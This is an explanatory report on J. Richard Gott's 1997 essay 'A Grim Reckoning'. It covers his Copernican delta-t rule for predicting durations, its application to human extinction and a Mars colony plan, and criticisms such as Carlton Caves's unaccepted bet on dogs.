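# J. Richard Gott III's 1997 essay "A Grim Reckoning"

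## The essay and the rule it explains

"A Grim Reckoning" is an essay by the American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III, published in the British weekly science magazine *New Scientist* on 15 November 1997. In about 2,300 words, Gott explains to general readers a rule for estimating how much longer something will last, based only on how long it has already lasted. He applies the rule to the human species and to human spaceflight, and concludes that we should soon found a self-supporting colony on Mars.

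Gott was then a professor of astrophysics at Princeton University, where he is now emeritus. According to *J. Richard Gott III*, a profile by the television series Closer To Truth, he earned a degree in mathematics at Harvard in 1969 and a doctorate at Princeton three years later. Physicists know him mainly for his work in cosmology and general relativity, including a solution of Einstein's equations in which two fast-moving cosmic strings would allow travel into the past.

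Gott first set out the rule in "Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects", which *Nature* published on 27 May 1993, four years before the essay. The essay is a popular version of that paper. It repeats the paper's estimates for our species and for spaceflight but leaves out the equations. It also reports how some of the rule's predictions had fared since 1993. Its occasion was the success of NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission in the summer of 1997. Most of Gott's critics argue with the *Nature* paper or with later press coverage, but the physicist Carlton Caves cites the essay in the second of his two critiques of the rule.

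The essay begins at the Berlin Wall, where Gott first thought of the rule, and then gives the version he prefers, which aims to be right 95 per cent of the time. He tests it on a British government and on New York plays. He then applies it to the human race, gives a range for its remaining time, and answers readers who think that modern technology puts our century in a special position. He thinks extinction is a real possibility, so he wants colonies in space as insurance, and he wants them quickly because the rule also suggests that human spaceflight may not last long. He outlines a rough scheme for eight settlers on Mars, and closes briefly with what else readers may and may not use the rule on.

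### The Berlin Wall and the arithmetic

In the summer of 1969, between his studies at Harvard and Princeton, Gott took a holiday in Europe and visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. He wondered how long it would last. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he noticed that the timing of his visit had nothing to do with the Wall's history. He later told the journalist Timothy Ferris, "I'm just travelling—you know, Europe on five dollars a day," in an interview that *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes at length.

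Gott divided the Wall's whole life into quarters. A visitor who turns up at a random moment has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the middle two. At the start of that middle half, one quarter of the Wall's life is over, so its future is three times as long as its past, and by the end three quarters are over, so its future is a third as long as its past. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott told a friend it had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later, in November 1989. According to *How to Predict Everything* (Ferris 1999), this success prompted Gott to write up the method.

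This was a weak test because Gott's forecast was made at even odds, and such a forecast will often come true whether or not the reasoning behind it is good. The same reasoning works with probabilities other than 50 per cent, and in the *Nature* paper Gott used 95 per cent, which he regards as the usual standard for a scientific prediction.

The middle 95 per cent of a lifetime excludes the first and last 2.5 per cent, or one fortieth at each end. An observer at the start of this middle portion has seen 1/40 of the lifetime and has 39/40 to come, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. By the end of the middle portion, only 1/40 of the lifetime remains, and the future is 1/39 as long as the past. On Gott's assumption, there is therefore a 95 per cent chance that the future duration lies between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times the present age.

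The essay stops before the general formula, but Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, gives a compact derivation, roughly as follows. Let *r* be the fraction of the total lifetime that has passed at the moment of observation. If the moment is random, every value of *r* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the chance that *r* is at most 0.2, for example, is 0.2. The ratio of future duration to present age is (1 − *r*)/*r*. For any multiple *Y*, this ratio is at least *Y* when *r* is at most 1/(1+*Y*), so the chance that the future will last at least *Y* times the present age is 1/(1+*Y*).

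Under Gott's rule, the chance that something will last for at least another *Y* times its present age is 1/(1+*Y*). Gott calls the reasoning behind it the delta-t argument. The 95 per cent range follows from the formula. The chance of lasting at least another 1/39 of the present age is 39/40, and the chance of lasting at least another 39 times the present age is 1/40, so the chance of lasting between those two lengths of time is 38/40, or 95 per cent.

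Suppose a traveller takes a ferry across a fjord and learns from a deckhand that the line has been running for 13 years. The traveller knows nothing about ferries or the local economy and had no reason to come this year rather than another. One thirty-ninth of 13 years is four months, and 39 times 13 years is 507 years. So the traveller can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the line will run for at least another four months but less than another 507 years. The general form of the rule gives the odds for other lengths of time, both within and beyond those limits.

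| The ferry runs for at least another | Multiple of present age (*Y*) | Chance by Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/39 | 97.5% |
| 4 years 4 months | 1/3 | 75% |
| 13 years | 1 | 50% |
| 39 years | 3 | 25% |
| 117 years | 9 | 10% |
| 507 years | 39 | 2.5% |

The 95 per cent range is hard to get wrong but gives the traveller little information, because its upper limit is 1,521 times its lower one, whatever the thing observed. The even-odds point is more informative. A thing has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it has lasted so far. For the Wall that point fell in 1977. The chance that it would stand for twenty years after the visit, 2.5 times its age at the time, was 1/(1+2.5), or about 29 per cent.

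The only input is the present age, and every prediction scales with it. A ferry line that had run for 26 years would get limits twice as far off. The rule therefore predicts longer futures for older things than for young ones, which is the reverse of what we assume about people and cars but not obviously wrong for religions or universities. The rule also gives a median but no finite average, because the small chances of enormous durations, shown in the last rows of the table, shrink too slowly as the durations grow.

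No one disputes this arithmetic. Caves accepts that the formula holds for a thing observed at a random moment, but he denies that it still justifies a forecast once the observer knows the thing's age.

### From place to time

Gott justifies the assumption of a random moment with the Copernican principle, which he words as the supposition that "one's location is unlikely to be special". He introduces it through the history of astronomy. In the sixteenth century Nicolaus Copernicus pointed out that the Earth goes round the Sun, which removed humanity from the centre of the Universe. Astronomers now know that the Sun is an unexceptional star among billions in an unexceptional galaxy.

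Gott's other episode is from the early twentieth century, when the astronomer Edwin Hubble found about the same number of galaxies receding from us in every direction. Astronomers concluded that the sky must look like that from every galaxy, although the finding seemed to put ours at the exact centre of a great explosion. If all the distances between galaxies grow in the same proportion, an observer in any galaxy will see the others moving away and will appear to be in the middle.

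Gott argues that the principle works because only a few of the places where an intelligent observer could be are special, so any given observer is more likely to be in one of the many that are not. He then says, in a single sentence, that the principle holds for moments in time as well as for the positions of galaxies.

Applying the Copernican principle to time is a bigger step than the essay suggests. The principle gave astronomers a reason to prefer one of the two pictures of the Universe that Hubble's observation had left them with. For time, Gott wants numbers, and "unlikely to be special" is too vague to supply them. The delta-t argument therefore has to assume that each moment in a thing's life is equally likely to be the moment of observation. "Special" can then mean something exact, such as falling in the first or last fortieth of that life. Gott does not argue for this stronger assumption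 in general. He makes it plausible case by case, as he did with his holiday in Berlin, so how far to trust the rule in a new case depends on whether one can justify the assumption in a similar way.

Gott also qualifies the 95 per cent version of the rule by applying it to a thing's "observable lifetime". In an interview with the American broadcaster PBS, he says that this ends either when the thing no longer exists or when nobody is left to see it. Strictly, the rule therefore concerns how long people will be able to go on observing a thing, though the difference hardly matters for a wall or a ferry line.

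### Where Gott would not use the rule

At the end of the essay, Gott invites readers to try the rule on their current relationship, their employer or their country. He says they can do this because the arrival of that week's *New Scientist* has no special connection to the history of any of these. He then names some cases where the rule fails or where something better is available.

A guest at a wedding should not use the rule to predict how long the marriage will last. The guest is there to see the marriage begin, so the moment of observation is not random. Two hours after the ceremony, the rule would give the marriage a 97.5 per cent chance of ending within 78 hours. The rule would also be unsuitable for a tourist who travelled to Berlin in November 1989 because the Wall was coming down. The delta-t argument does not apply when the observer is looking now because the thing is beginning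 or ending.

The exclusion applies to weddings but not to marriages already under way. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) returns to this passage of the essay and says that people already married on the day his *Nature* paper appeared could have used the rule. His example is Prince Charles and Princess Diana, who had then been married for 11.8 years and divorced 3.26 years later.

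Intelligent life appeared only long after the Big Bang, so nobody could have observed the early part of the Universe's history. An observation is therefore not equally likely to fall at any moment of the Universe's life, which the rule requires. The Wall meets this requirement because tourists could visit it in any year of its existence.

Gott also thinks that life descended from Earth is unlikely to last for ever. Our species is about 200,000 years old and the Universe about 13.8 billion, or 69,000 times older. If our line of intelligent observers went on without end, its age would eventually almost equal the Universe's, and nearly all its members would live after that point. We live when the two ages are very different, which would make us very special. This argument uses the Copernican principle but not the formula.

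Gott also excludes human lifespans from the rule, though less strictly. The assumption of a random moment holds here, since a magazine reaches its readers at no particular point in their lives. He excludes lifespans because records of how long other people have lived give a better answer. He points out that someone who consults those records still assumes they are not special, but as one person among many rather than as an observer at one moment among many.

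His 2007 paper shows how much such records can help. When the *Nature* paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been President for 127 days, so the rule predicted with 95 per cent confidence that he would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding constitutional rules and the past odds of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared. Gott compares the rule to a telescope that places an X-ray source inside a large box on the sky. That measurement is still correct if a sharper instrument later finds the source in a smaller box.

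The comparison is fair to the wide range, but less so to the other odds that the same formula produces. As Caves points out, it gives a 60-year-old an even chance of living to 120. Tables of human lifespans show that this is far too high, so here the records contradict the rule's answer rather than just sharpening it. Gott argues that the rule should be judged over people of all ages together, and he calculates that the 95 per cent range would hold for 96 per cent of everyone alive in 1993.

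Gott considers the rule most useful where no such table exists. We have no records of how long other intelligent species last, so he applies the rule to the human race's age of 200,000 years and predicts, with 95 per cent confidence, that it will last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

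## What the essay says about humanity's future

The lower of these limits is 200,000 years divided by 39, which *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials* gives as 5,128 years before rounding. Including the years already past, our species would last between 205,000 and 8 million years. Gott compares this range with the fossil record. *Homo erectus*, which he counts as our ancestor, lasted 1.6 million years and the Neanderthals 300,000. The average mammal species lasts 2 million, and even *Tyrannosaurus rex* lasted only 2.5 million. All of these fall within his range, but they were very likely to, because its upper end is 39 times its lower end.

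In his 2007 paper, Gott compares the first range with a second one based only on mammals. He assumes that the lifespans of mammal species follow an exponential distribution, so a species' yearly risk of extinction does not change with age. If the average lifespan is 2 million years, a mammal species picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. He finds the similarity "sobering" because the first range is based only on our species' age, which the second does not use. However, only the upper limits are close. The lower limit for mammals is ten times higher, and a mammal species has even odds of lasting about 1.4 million more years, compared with 200,000 for humans under Gott's rule.

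The age of 200,000 years was a reasonable figure in 1997. In 2017, researchers dated early *Homo sapiens* fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco to about 300,000 years ago, which is now the usual figure for the age of our species. Using it raises both of Gott's limits by half, to 7,700 years and 11.7 million years, but doesn't change the mammal range.

By Gott's rule, humanity is unlikely to die out soon, whichever date is used. A species 200,000 years old has about one chance in 2,000 of dying out in the next hundred years, and an older species has a smaller chance. Gott's pessimism comes from his arguments about population and spaceflight.

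### Counting births instead of years

Gott answers readers who think that modern discoveries make our century special. He argues that you probably live in a century with a high population, because most people are born in such centuries. More people also make more discoveries, so it is not surprising that you live in a century with many of them.

This does not fit the species estimate. To turn 200,000 years into a range, Gott has to treat you as equally likely to find yourself in any year of human history. If births are concentrated in the crowded centuries, you are more likely to find yourself in one of those. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, a century adds 13 billion people. That is more than a fifth of the 60 billion or so born so far, in one two-thousandth of the time.

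The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, runs Gott's rule on a "population clock", which advances by one at every birth. With 60 billion births in the past, the rule gives a 95 per cent chance that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion are still to come. To convert births into years, Bostrom assumes that the population levels out at 12 billion and that people live for 80 years, which means 150 million births a year. The rule then gives a 75 per cent chance that our species ends within 1,200 years.

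The table compares the two ways of counting. Its results were calculated for this report by applying the formula to Gott's and Bostrom's starting figures, assuming a constant 130 million births a year.

| | Counting by years | Counting by births |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit of the 95 per cent range | 5,100 years | 12 years |
| Even chance of lasting at least | 200,000 years | 460 years |
| Upper limit of the 95 per cent range | 7.8 million years | 18,000 years |
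| Chance of extinction within a century | 0.05% | 18% |

The same rule gives chances of human extinction that differ by a factor of more than 350, depending on whether it is applied to years or births. The figures for births are also uncertain. Some estimates of past births are nearly twice as high, and a total of 117 billion would lower the 18 per cent chance of extinction to 10. The figures also assume a constant birth rate. If it fell to a million a year, 2.3 trillion births would take more than 2 million years, so a small population could have a very long future by either measure.

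Counting by births fits Gott's reasoning better than counting by years. A tourist could have visited the Berlin Wall in any year it stood, but people can wonder about the future of the species only while they are alive, and far more people have been alive recently than in most of the past 200,000 years. Gott relies on this when he explains why we live in an interesting century, but he does not apply it to the species estimate or tell readers how much doing so would shorten it.

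### The doomsday argument

When Gott counts by births, his reasoning resembles the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in the order of births makes a very large future population less probable. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in print from 1989. Gott arrived at his version independently. He mentions Carter, Leslie and the physicist Holger Nielsen in the essay as colleagues with similar conclusions, but does not use the term "doomsday argument."

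Gott illustrates the reasoning with an example adapted from Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered from 1 to 10, and another holds balls numbered from 1 to 1,000. You choose an urn without knowing which it is and draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the 10-ball urn and one in a thousand from the 1,000-ball urn, so the odds are now 100 to 1 that you chose the 10-ball urn.

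In the doomsday argument, your place in the order of births corresponds to the ball, and the total number of humans who will ever live corresponds to the size of the urn. Bostrom works through a case with only two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose you give the smaller total a 5 per cent chance before considering your place in the order of births. You are roughly the 60 billionth human, which is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so the chance of the smaller total rises to about 98 per cent.

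Leslie's argument shifts the probability a person already assigns to each outcome, so the result depends on their starting estimate. Someone who had given the smaller total only one chance in 10,000 would raise that to about 9 per cent, and could still expect a long future for humanity. Gott's rule doesn't use such a starting estimate, so it gives everyone the same forecast. Bostrom thinks this omission is fatal to Gott's version, and suspects that Leslie's also fails, for other reasons.

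Gott and Leslie also differ over what we should do. Leslie hopes that people who accept the argument will work harder to prevent disasters on Earth, for instance through nuclear disarmament or a warning system for meteors, while Gott proposes that we leave the planet.

### The Galaxy and intelligent machines

Gott puts our chance of colonising the whole Galaxy at about one in a billion. Settlement on that scale would multiply our population by about a billion, so you would have to be among the first billionth of all humans, and he takes the chance of that to be one in a billion. The figure is this extreme only because it is based on counting births. Counting by years, the chance that our species lasts even another billion years is about one in 5,000.

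Gott extends the point to other civilisations. He argues that few of them can have colonised their galaxies, because otherwise you would probably be living in one that had. Since you still live on your home planet, a good share of all intelligent observers must live on theirs, which he thinks explains why nobody has colonised us. These are broad conclusions to draw from where a single reader lives.

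Gott uses the same reasoning against the hope that new technology will save us. He says some people might expect space travel, genetic engineering and computers to produce new intelligent species, including machines, that would continue our lineage. Gott argues that if a discovery made this century guaranteed that lineage a billion-year future, almost all the intelligent observers in its history would live after the discovery. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for you to live just when the discovery was made, 200,000 years into that history. So if you think a current discovery will dramatically lengthen our future, he writes, you must ask yourself "why am I not already one of its products?"

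The argument works only if those products belong to the same group of observers as the reader. Gott assumes this without defending it. In the 2007 paper, he describes an intelligent species as one that can reason abstractly and ask how long it will last. By that definition, a machine that can ask this question counts, whether or not it has experiences. But if the right group is human beings, on the grounds that a human reader could never have been a machine, then a billion years of machines would not make our position unusual. The fact that we are not machines would then not be evidence about whether they are coming.

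Even with Gott's assumption, the argument is evidence only against successors who are numerous and last a long time. Machines that ended humanity but did not last long themselves would add few observers, so the argument does not make them improbable. The essay does not consider this case. The dangers it lists are drastic climate change, nuclear war, an asteroid or comet, and an unexpected catastrophe such as a bad epidemic. It does not list artificial intelligence, and it mentions intelligent machines only as a false hope.

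Gott's question also raises a problem for his own remedy, space colonies. If colonies would greatly lengthen our future, most people will live after the colonies are founded, and we might ask why we are not already colonists. Gott accepts this argument against colonizing the Galaxy but says it does not rule out a few colonies nearer home. That seems right, but it limits what he can promise, because by his own reasoning a colony is less likely to succeed the more it would add to the number of people who ever live.

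### Why Gott is in a hurry

Gott argues that we should start settling Mars soon, even if the species has at least another 5,100 years. He says that if we wait a few centuries for it to become easy, we may not be able to go.

Human spaceflight began with Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth in April 1961, so it was 32 years old when the *Nature* paper appeared in 1993. The rule gave it between 10 months and 1,248 more years. Years in which nobody flies do not count towards the upper limit, but even that limit is much shorter than the shortest future the 95 per cent range allows for our species. On these figures, we will probably lose the means of leaving Earth long before we die out. In his PBS interview, when spaceflight was 37 years old, Gott called this a brief window of opportunity.

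The two ranges differ only because the two ages differ. The rule predicts a short future for anything new, including some of the dangers Gott wants to escape. Nuclear weapons were 52 years old when the essay came out, so by the rule they had an even chance of being gone within another 52 years. Gott does not mention this, though it makes the case for hurrying less one-sided than he suggests.

His choice of spaceflight as a subject may also break his own rule about weddings. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, discussed a later version of the argument in which spaceflight was 48 years old. One reader replied that people wonder how long spaceflight will last only because civilisation does not yet depend on it. If it became essential, they would stop asking, so the people who ask must be concentrated near the beginning. Another reader doubted that anyone would stop asking soon.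 The objection still has some force, since Gott wrote about spaceflight because its future was in doubt.

Gott's better evidence comes from the history of budgets and plans, and a reader can take it seriously without accepting his rule. In 1969 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun planned to send astronauts to Mars by 1982, and in 1989 President George Bush proposed to do it by 2019. The goal had gone from 13 years away to 30. Gott thinks that if we had put off the Moon landings for three decades, hoping for an easier time, we might never have made them, because there was less money by then. In his 2007 paper, he adds that the Egyptians gave up building pyramids and the Chinese gave up the long voyages of their admiral Cheng Ho.

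### Eight settlers on Mars

Gott proposes sending people to Mars to stay. He asks how many launches of a rocket like the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, would land eight people with enough supplies for 30 years, assuming they recycle well. In that time they would have 16 children and use Martian materials to build a habitat for everyone. Thirty years later, without further supplies from Earth, the children would have enlarged it to house 32 grandchildren. Frozen eggs and sperm would add genetic variety. He calls this a bargain because the descendants do most of the work. He adds that if disaster struck the Earth, some of them might return to repopulate it.

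Gott wants the colony to support itself because he expects the funding to stop. He also would not bring the astronauts home, because that would use part of a limited budget to move people away from where they are useful.

Gott mostly poses these as questions in the essay. In the 2007 paper, he answers them with figures and sets a deadline. Spaceflight was then 45 years old, so by his rule it had an even chance of lasting another 45, and he proposes founding the colony within that time, by about 2051. To be cautious, he assumes no more launch capacity than NASA had used in the previous 45 years. He counts 13 Saturn V rockets at 127 tons each and 115 Space Shuttle flights at 77 tons each, for a total of 10,506 tons in low Earth orbit. Using a ratio from the Mars advocate Robert Zubrin, he calculates that this would be enough to put 2,146 tons on the surface of Mars.

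The settlers would need far less. The physicist Gerard O'Neill had estimated that a closed, self-supporting colony in space would need 50 tons per person, or 400 tons for eight people. Two crew ships and two emergency return vehicles bring the total to 501 tons. Gott also compares this total with what could be launched on the Ares V, a heavy rocket that NASA was then designing. If the rocket took 11 years to develop, 68 launches in the remaining 34 years could deliver 1,808 tons.

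The launch figures are generous. A Shuttle could carry less than 30 tons of cargo, so the 77-ton figure must be roughly the weight of the Shuttle itself, which came back down after every flight. NASA also never built the Ares V. But 27 tons of cargo per Shuttle flight would still leave about 970 tons for Mars, nearly twice what Gott needs.

The figure of 50 tons per person is the weaker one. It covers biomass and shielding, but a colony cut off from Earth would also have to make its own spare parts, medicines and electronics, and eight people cannot run the industries needed to make those. Several readers of Centauri Dreams pointed out that nobody has built a self-supporting, high-technology settlement even in Antarctica, where the air is breathable. Gott shows that we could get the settlers and their supplies to Mars, but not that they could survive without help from Earth, as they would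 have to for the colony to serve as insurance.

To limit their exposure to radiation, Gott says, settlers born on Mars would live ten metres underground and spend less than 31 hours a week on the surface. Even then, he estimates that radiation could cut their average lifespan from 77.1 years to 70.7, which he considers a worthy sacrifice if our species lasts longer. If each couple has four children, he expects the colony to grow from eight settlers to 8,000 people in 300 years and 8 million in 600.

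Gott also gives us a 50 per cent chance of ever colonising another planet. You were born on the first planet to have humans born on it. If you are a random human, he argues, there is an even chance that your planet is in the first half of all the planets where humans will ever be born. Since yours is the first, being in the first half means there will be at least two. But the same reasoning would give the same answer for any species that has only ever lived on one planet, and for humans 100,000 years ago, so it can't be used to judge whether rockets, or a plan for using them, have improved our chances.

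### Spaceflight since the essay

Gott's 1993 estimate gave human spaceflight even odds of ending by 2025, and it is still going. In late 2026 it is 65 years old, so the rule now gives it an even chance of lasting into the early 2090s. Under the rule, this date gets later for as long as people keep flying, so the 2051 target does not predict when human spaceflight will end. Twenty of the 45 years leading to that target have passed, and nobody has been to Mars.

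Bush's target date of 2019 passed unmet, as von Braun's had. The most ambitious plans now come from a private company, Elon Musk's SpaceX. TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图* reports that in July 2026 Musk said he aimed to send the first supplies to the Moon and Mars by the end of the year. He hoped to land people on Mars within five years and to have thousands there in 10 to 12. Folk's (2026) *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* reports that he also wants up to tens of thousands of people at a Moon base within ten years, a number he admitted was rather outrageous. Gott thinks the Moon is too hostile to settle. Musk's timetable, like von Braun's, is much faster than Gott's.

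Governments have moved more slowly. In 2026 NASA's Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon without landing. They were the first people to travel beyond low Earth orbit since 1972. NASA plans to keep the next mission, Artemis III, in Earth orbit and to put two astronauts on the lunar surface in 2028.

Gott worried in 1997 that a day might come when nobody alive could say "I walked on the Moon". Four of the twelve men who walked there are still living: Buzz Aldrin (96), David Scott (94), Charles Duke (91) and Harrison Schmitt (91).

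## The predictions offered as evidence, and the bet on dogs

Nobody alive today will learn whether Gott is right about how long the human race will last, so he looks for support in things that end sooner. "A Grim Reckoning" reports two tests, and Gott added many more over the next ten years.

In the first test, in September 1993, the mathematicians Peter Landsberg, Jeff Dewynne and Colin Please, of the University of Southampton, applied Gott's rule to Britain's Conservative government in *Rise and Fall*, a letter to *Nature*. The party had held power for 14 years, so they predicted with 95 per cent confidence that it would stay in power for between 4.3 months and 546 more years. It lost power about three and a half years later, in May 1997. An election had to be held by that spring, so anyone who followed British politics already had a better guide to when the government might fall.

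Gott ran the second test himself. On 27 May 1993, the day his *Nature* paper appeared, he found 44 plays and musicals listed as running in New York and telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. Thirty-six had closed by the time of the essay, all within their 95 per cent ranges. The number had risen to 40 by Gott's 2007 paper. An article quoted in *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion, puts it at 42 by 2016, with two shows still open. The shows still running in 2007 were very unlikely to fall outside their ranges, because they had all passed their lower limits by then, and a show that was five years old in 1993 would have to run until 2188 to pass its upper limit.

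The largest test, also in the 2007 paper, covers the 313 heads of state and government in office on the same day in 1993. By July 2003 the rule had been right about 295 of them and wrong about 17, a success rate of 94.55 per cent. One case was undecided. Gott assumed that none of those still in office would stay past 100 years of age.

He also made or reported many individual forecasts. One concerned the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. The table lists some of his successes. Its last column gives the probability, according to the formula, that the end in each case would come at least as early as it did.

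| Forecast | Present age | 95 per cent range | Ended after another | Chance by the rule of an end this early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative government | 14 years | 4.3 months to 546 years | 3.6 years | 20% |
| *The Will Rogers Follies* | 757 days | 19 days to 81 years | 101 days | 12% |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 days | 15 hours to 936 days | 765 days | 97% |
| *Cats* | 3,885 days | 100 days to 415 years | 2,663 days | 41% |
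| Saddam Hussein's presidency | 5,064 days | 130 days to 541 years | 3,604 days | 42% |
| Democratic control of the US House | 14,024 days | 359 days to 1,497 years | 586 days | 4% |
| White Sox without a title | 79 years | 2 to 3,081 years | 9 years | 10% |

### What a score of 95 per cent shows

If you pick a group of things without regard to their ages, the rule should be right for roughly 95 per cent of them, even if it is useless for forecasting any one of them. Suppose a gym sells only one-year memberships, the same number every day, with no renewals. On any given day, one member in forty joined within the past nine days and one in forty has no more than nine days left, so the 95 per cent range is correct for 95 per cent of the members. But the rule gives someone who joined six months ago a one-in-four chance of staying for at least another 18 months, when that person's membership has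 only six months left.

The predictions about world leaders failed about as often as this arithmetic leads us to expect. Five per cent of the 312 decided cases is about 16, and 17 failed. More would have failed if Gott's paper had come out just after a wave of revolutions, because too many leaders would have been in the first fortieth of their time in office. So the result is evidence that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day in world politics, but not that the rule gives the right odds for a leader who has served, say, twelve years.

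Single forecasts are weaker evidence still, because the range is so wide. Caves makes this point with *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott gave it between 3.15 and 4,800 more years, and Caves replies that anyone could have given a range that wide without analysis. He thinks we should look instead at the high chances the rule gives to very long futures, such as a one-in-five chance that *Nature* lasts at least another 492 years. Caves tries a different model, in which an established periodical has a constant risk of closing and lasts 60 more years on average. That chance then falls to about one in 3,600. *Nature* is still publishing, which fits both forecasts.

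*Cats* shows how wide the range is. Caves found that the show was still running on 30 November 1999, after 6,263 days. Under the rule, it then had a one-in-five chance of running for at least about 69 more years. It closed 285 days later. The chance of it closing that early was about 4 per cent under the rule, but a forecast made on 30 November would still have counted as a success because the lower limit was 161 days.

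Gott also counts the White Sox's 2005 World Series win as a success. A fairer test is to compare the probability his rule gave to a win that soon with the probability from another method. The rule gave 10 per cent, as the table shows. Caves uses a crude model in which each of 30 clubs is equally likely to win in any year, and it did better, giving 26 per cent.

### The bet on dogs

The *Nature* paper made headlines in 1993. The Associated Press opened with "Repent, The End of the World May be Nearer Than You Think", and Science Musings' newspaper column that June was titled *Astrophysicist’s apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless* (1993). The dispute with Caves began with Ferris's article in *The New Yorker* of July 1999. Ferris described the rule favourably and reported Gott's remark that, with 36 shows closed and all within its range, he was "batting a thousand".

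Caves found the magazine on his desk at the University of New Mexico when he returned from a research visit. He was astonished that Gott offered the rule as universal, regardless of what else one knew about the thing in question, and he set out to find the mistake. In January 2000 he posted a rebuttal that included a bet. Few people would live to collect on a bet about human survival, so he chose dogs, which die sooner.

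Caves emailed his department twice, in October and December 1999, asking about people's pets. He got details of 24 dogs and put a notarised list of their names, breeds and dates of birth in his personnel file. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its present age. Six were over ten, so they would have to live past 20 to do so. Caves offered Gott a bet on each of these six at odds of 2 to 1. Gott would collect $2,000 if the dog reached twice its present age and pay $1,000 if it died first.

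By Gott's rule this was a very good offer. On each dog he had an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000, for an average gain of $500 a dog, or $3,000 for all six. (Caves's preprint of 2000 gives the expected gain as $6,000, and his 2008 paper gives $3,000.) Gott would break even if two dogs survived, so he would lose money only if at least five of the six fell short. Under the rule, the chance of that was 7 in 64, or 11 per cent, and the chance that all six would fall short was 1 in 64.

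Gott turned down the bet. "I don't do bets," he says in Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). Caves took the refusal as an admission that Gott did not believe his own predictions in this case.

In May and June 2008 Caves contacted the owners again and learned that all six dogs had died. None had doubled its age, which even the youngest would not have done until late 2009, so Caves would have won $6,000.

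### A random dog or this dog

Gott refused both because he disliked betting and because he thought this bet was biased. He told Physics World that the rule works for a dog picked at random from the 24, but Caves had picked the oldest. He predicted that his 95 per cent range would be right for about 95 per cent of the 24 dogs.

In his 2007 paper, Gott reports that when he checked with Caves in April 2000, all 24 dogs were alive and had passed their lower limits. Unless a dog broke the longevity record of 29.4 years, only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, could outlive their upper limits, so the range would be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. Gott says the rule should also work for your own dog, if you had one on the date of the forecast, because your dog is unlikely to be special.

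Gott is right that Caves took age into account when choosing the six dogs. The rule underestimates how long puppies will live and overestimates how long old dogs will live. It gives a six-month-old puppy an even chance of dying within six months, and a 12-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24. In a group of mixed ages, these errors can offset each other and make the overall score look good.

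But Gott's reply doesn't help with the forecasts people care about. As Caves points out, Gott keeps making predictions about single things whose age he knows, and then wants the rule judged on whole groups. The Berlin Wall, for example, was a single wall that he knew was eight years old. The owner of a 12-year-old dog is in the same position, and also knows that 12 is old for a dog. Gott's comparison with a telescope defends only the 95 per cent range. For this dog's remaining life, that range runs from about four months to 468 years and very probably contains the right answer, but Caves's bet was about the rule's even odds, which were wrong.

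The bet counts less against the essay than against the idea of a universal rule, because Gott had already told the essay's readers to prefer records of lifespans where they exist.

### The later press

The bet brought the rule more sceptical coverage. In his *New York Times* article *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, Glanz (2000) wrote about the dogs and the evening in 1996 when Gott gave him the White Sox forecast. He had doubted the rule at the time and had not written about it. His article mistakenly gives humanity between 200,000 and 8 million *more* years. Those are Gott's limits for our whole lifespan, so the article's lower limit is about forty times too high.

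*The New York Times* returned to the subject in July 2007, this time with a column supporting Gott. In *A Survival Imperative for Space Colonization*, John Tierney wrote that Gott's credentials as a prophet had grown stronger since 1993. He cited the 313 leaders and listed dogs among the rule's successes. He also wrote that Gott had computed "with scientific certainty" that humanity would survive at least 5,100 more years, though Gott had put the probability at 97.5 per cent.

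Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007) agreed that we should found self-sufficient colonies, and quoted Tierney's suggestion that a typical civilisation works out that it is in danger and dies out anyway. In the comments on Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson offered a counterexample to Gott's rule. Australia's population, then about 21 million, had been above 4 million for over a century, and he saw nothing special about the present moment in that history. The rule therefore implied about one chance in forty that the population would fall below 4 million within three years.

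Tierney's article was one reason Caves published his second critique in 2008. *Nature* had rejected the original version in 2000, on the grounds that it had already printed enough comment on Gott's paper.

### Sober's stronger test

The philosopher Elliott Sober does not accept Gott's view that we have no relevant records for humanity. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), he quotes the essay's remark that we know only one human race. He answers that we know how long many other species have lasted, and asks why that should not count. We also know something about walls and repressive governments.

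Sober compares Gott's tests to checking whether a coin is fair by tossing it a hundred times and seeing whether it lands heads between 1 and 99 per cent of the time. Nearly any coin would pass, fair or not. He would rather test everything the rule predicts. For something 50 years old, the rule gives a 20 per cent chance of lasting between 33 and 75 more years and a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 17 and 150 more. It also gives a probability for every other interval, and each can be compared with the observed frequency.

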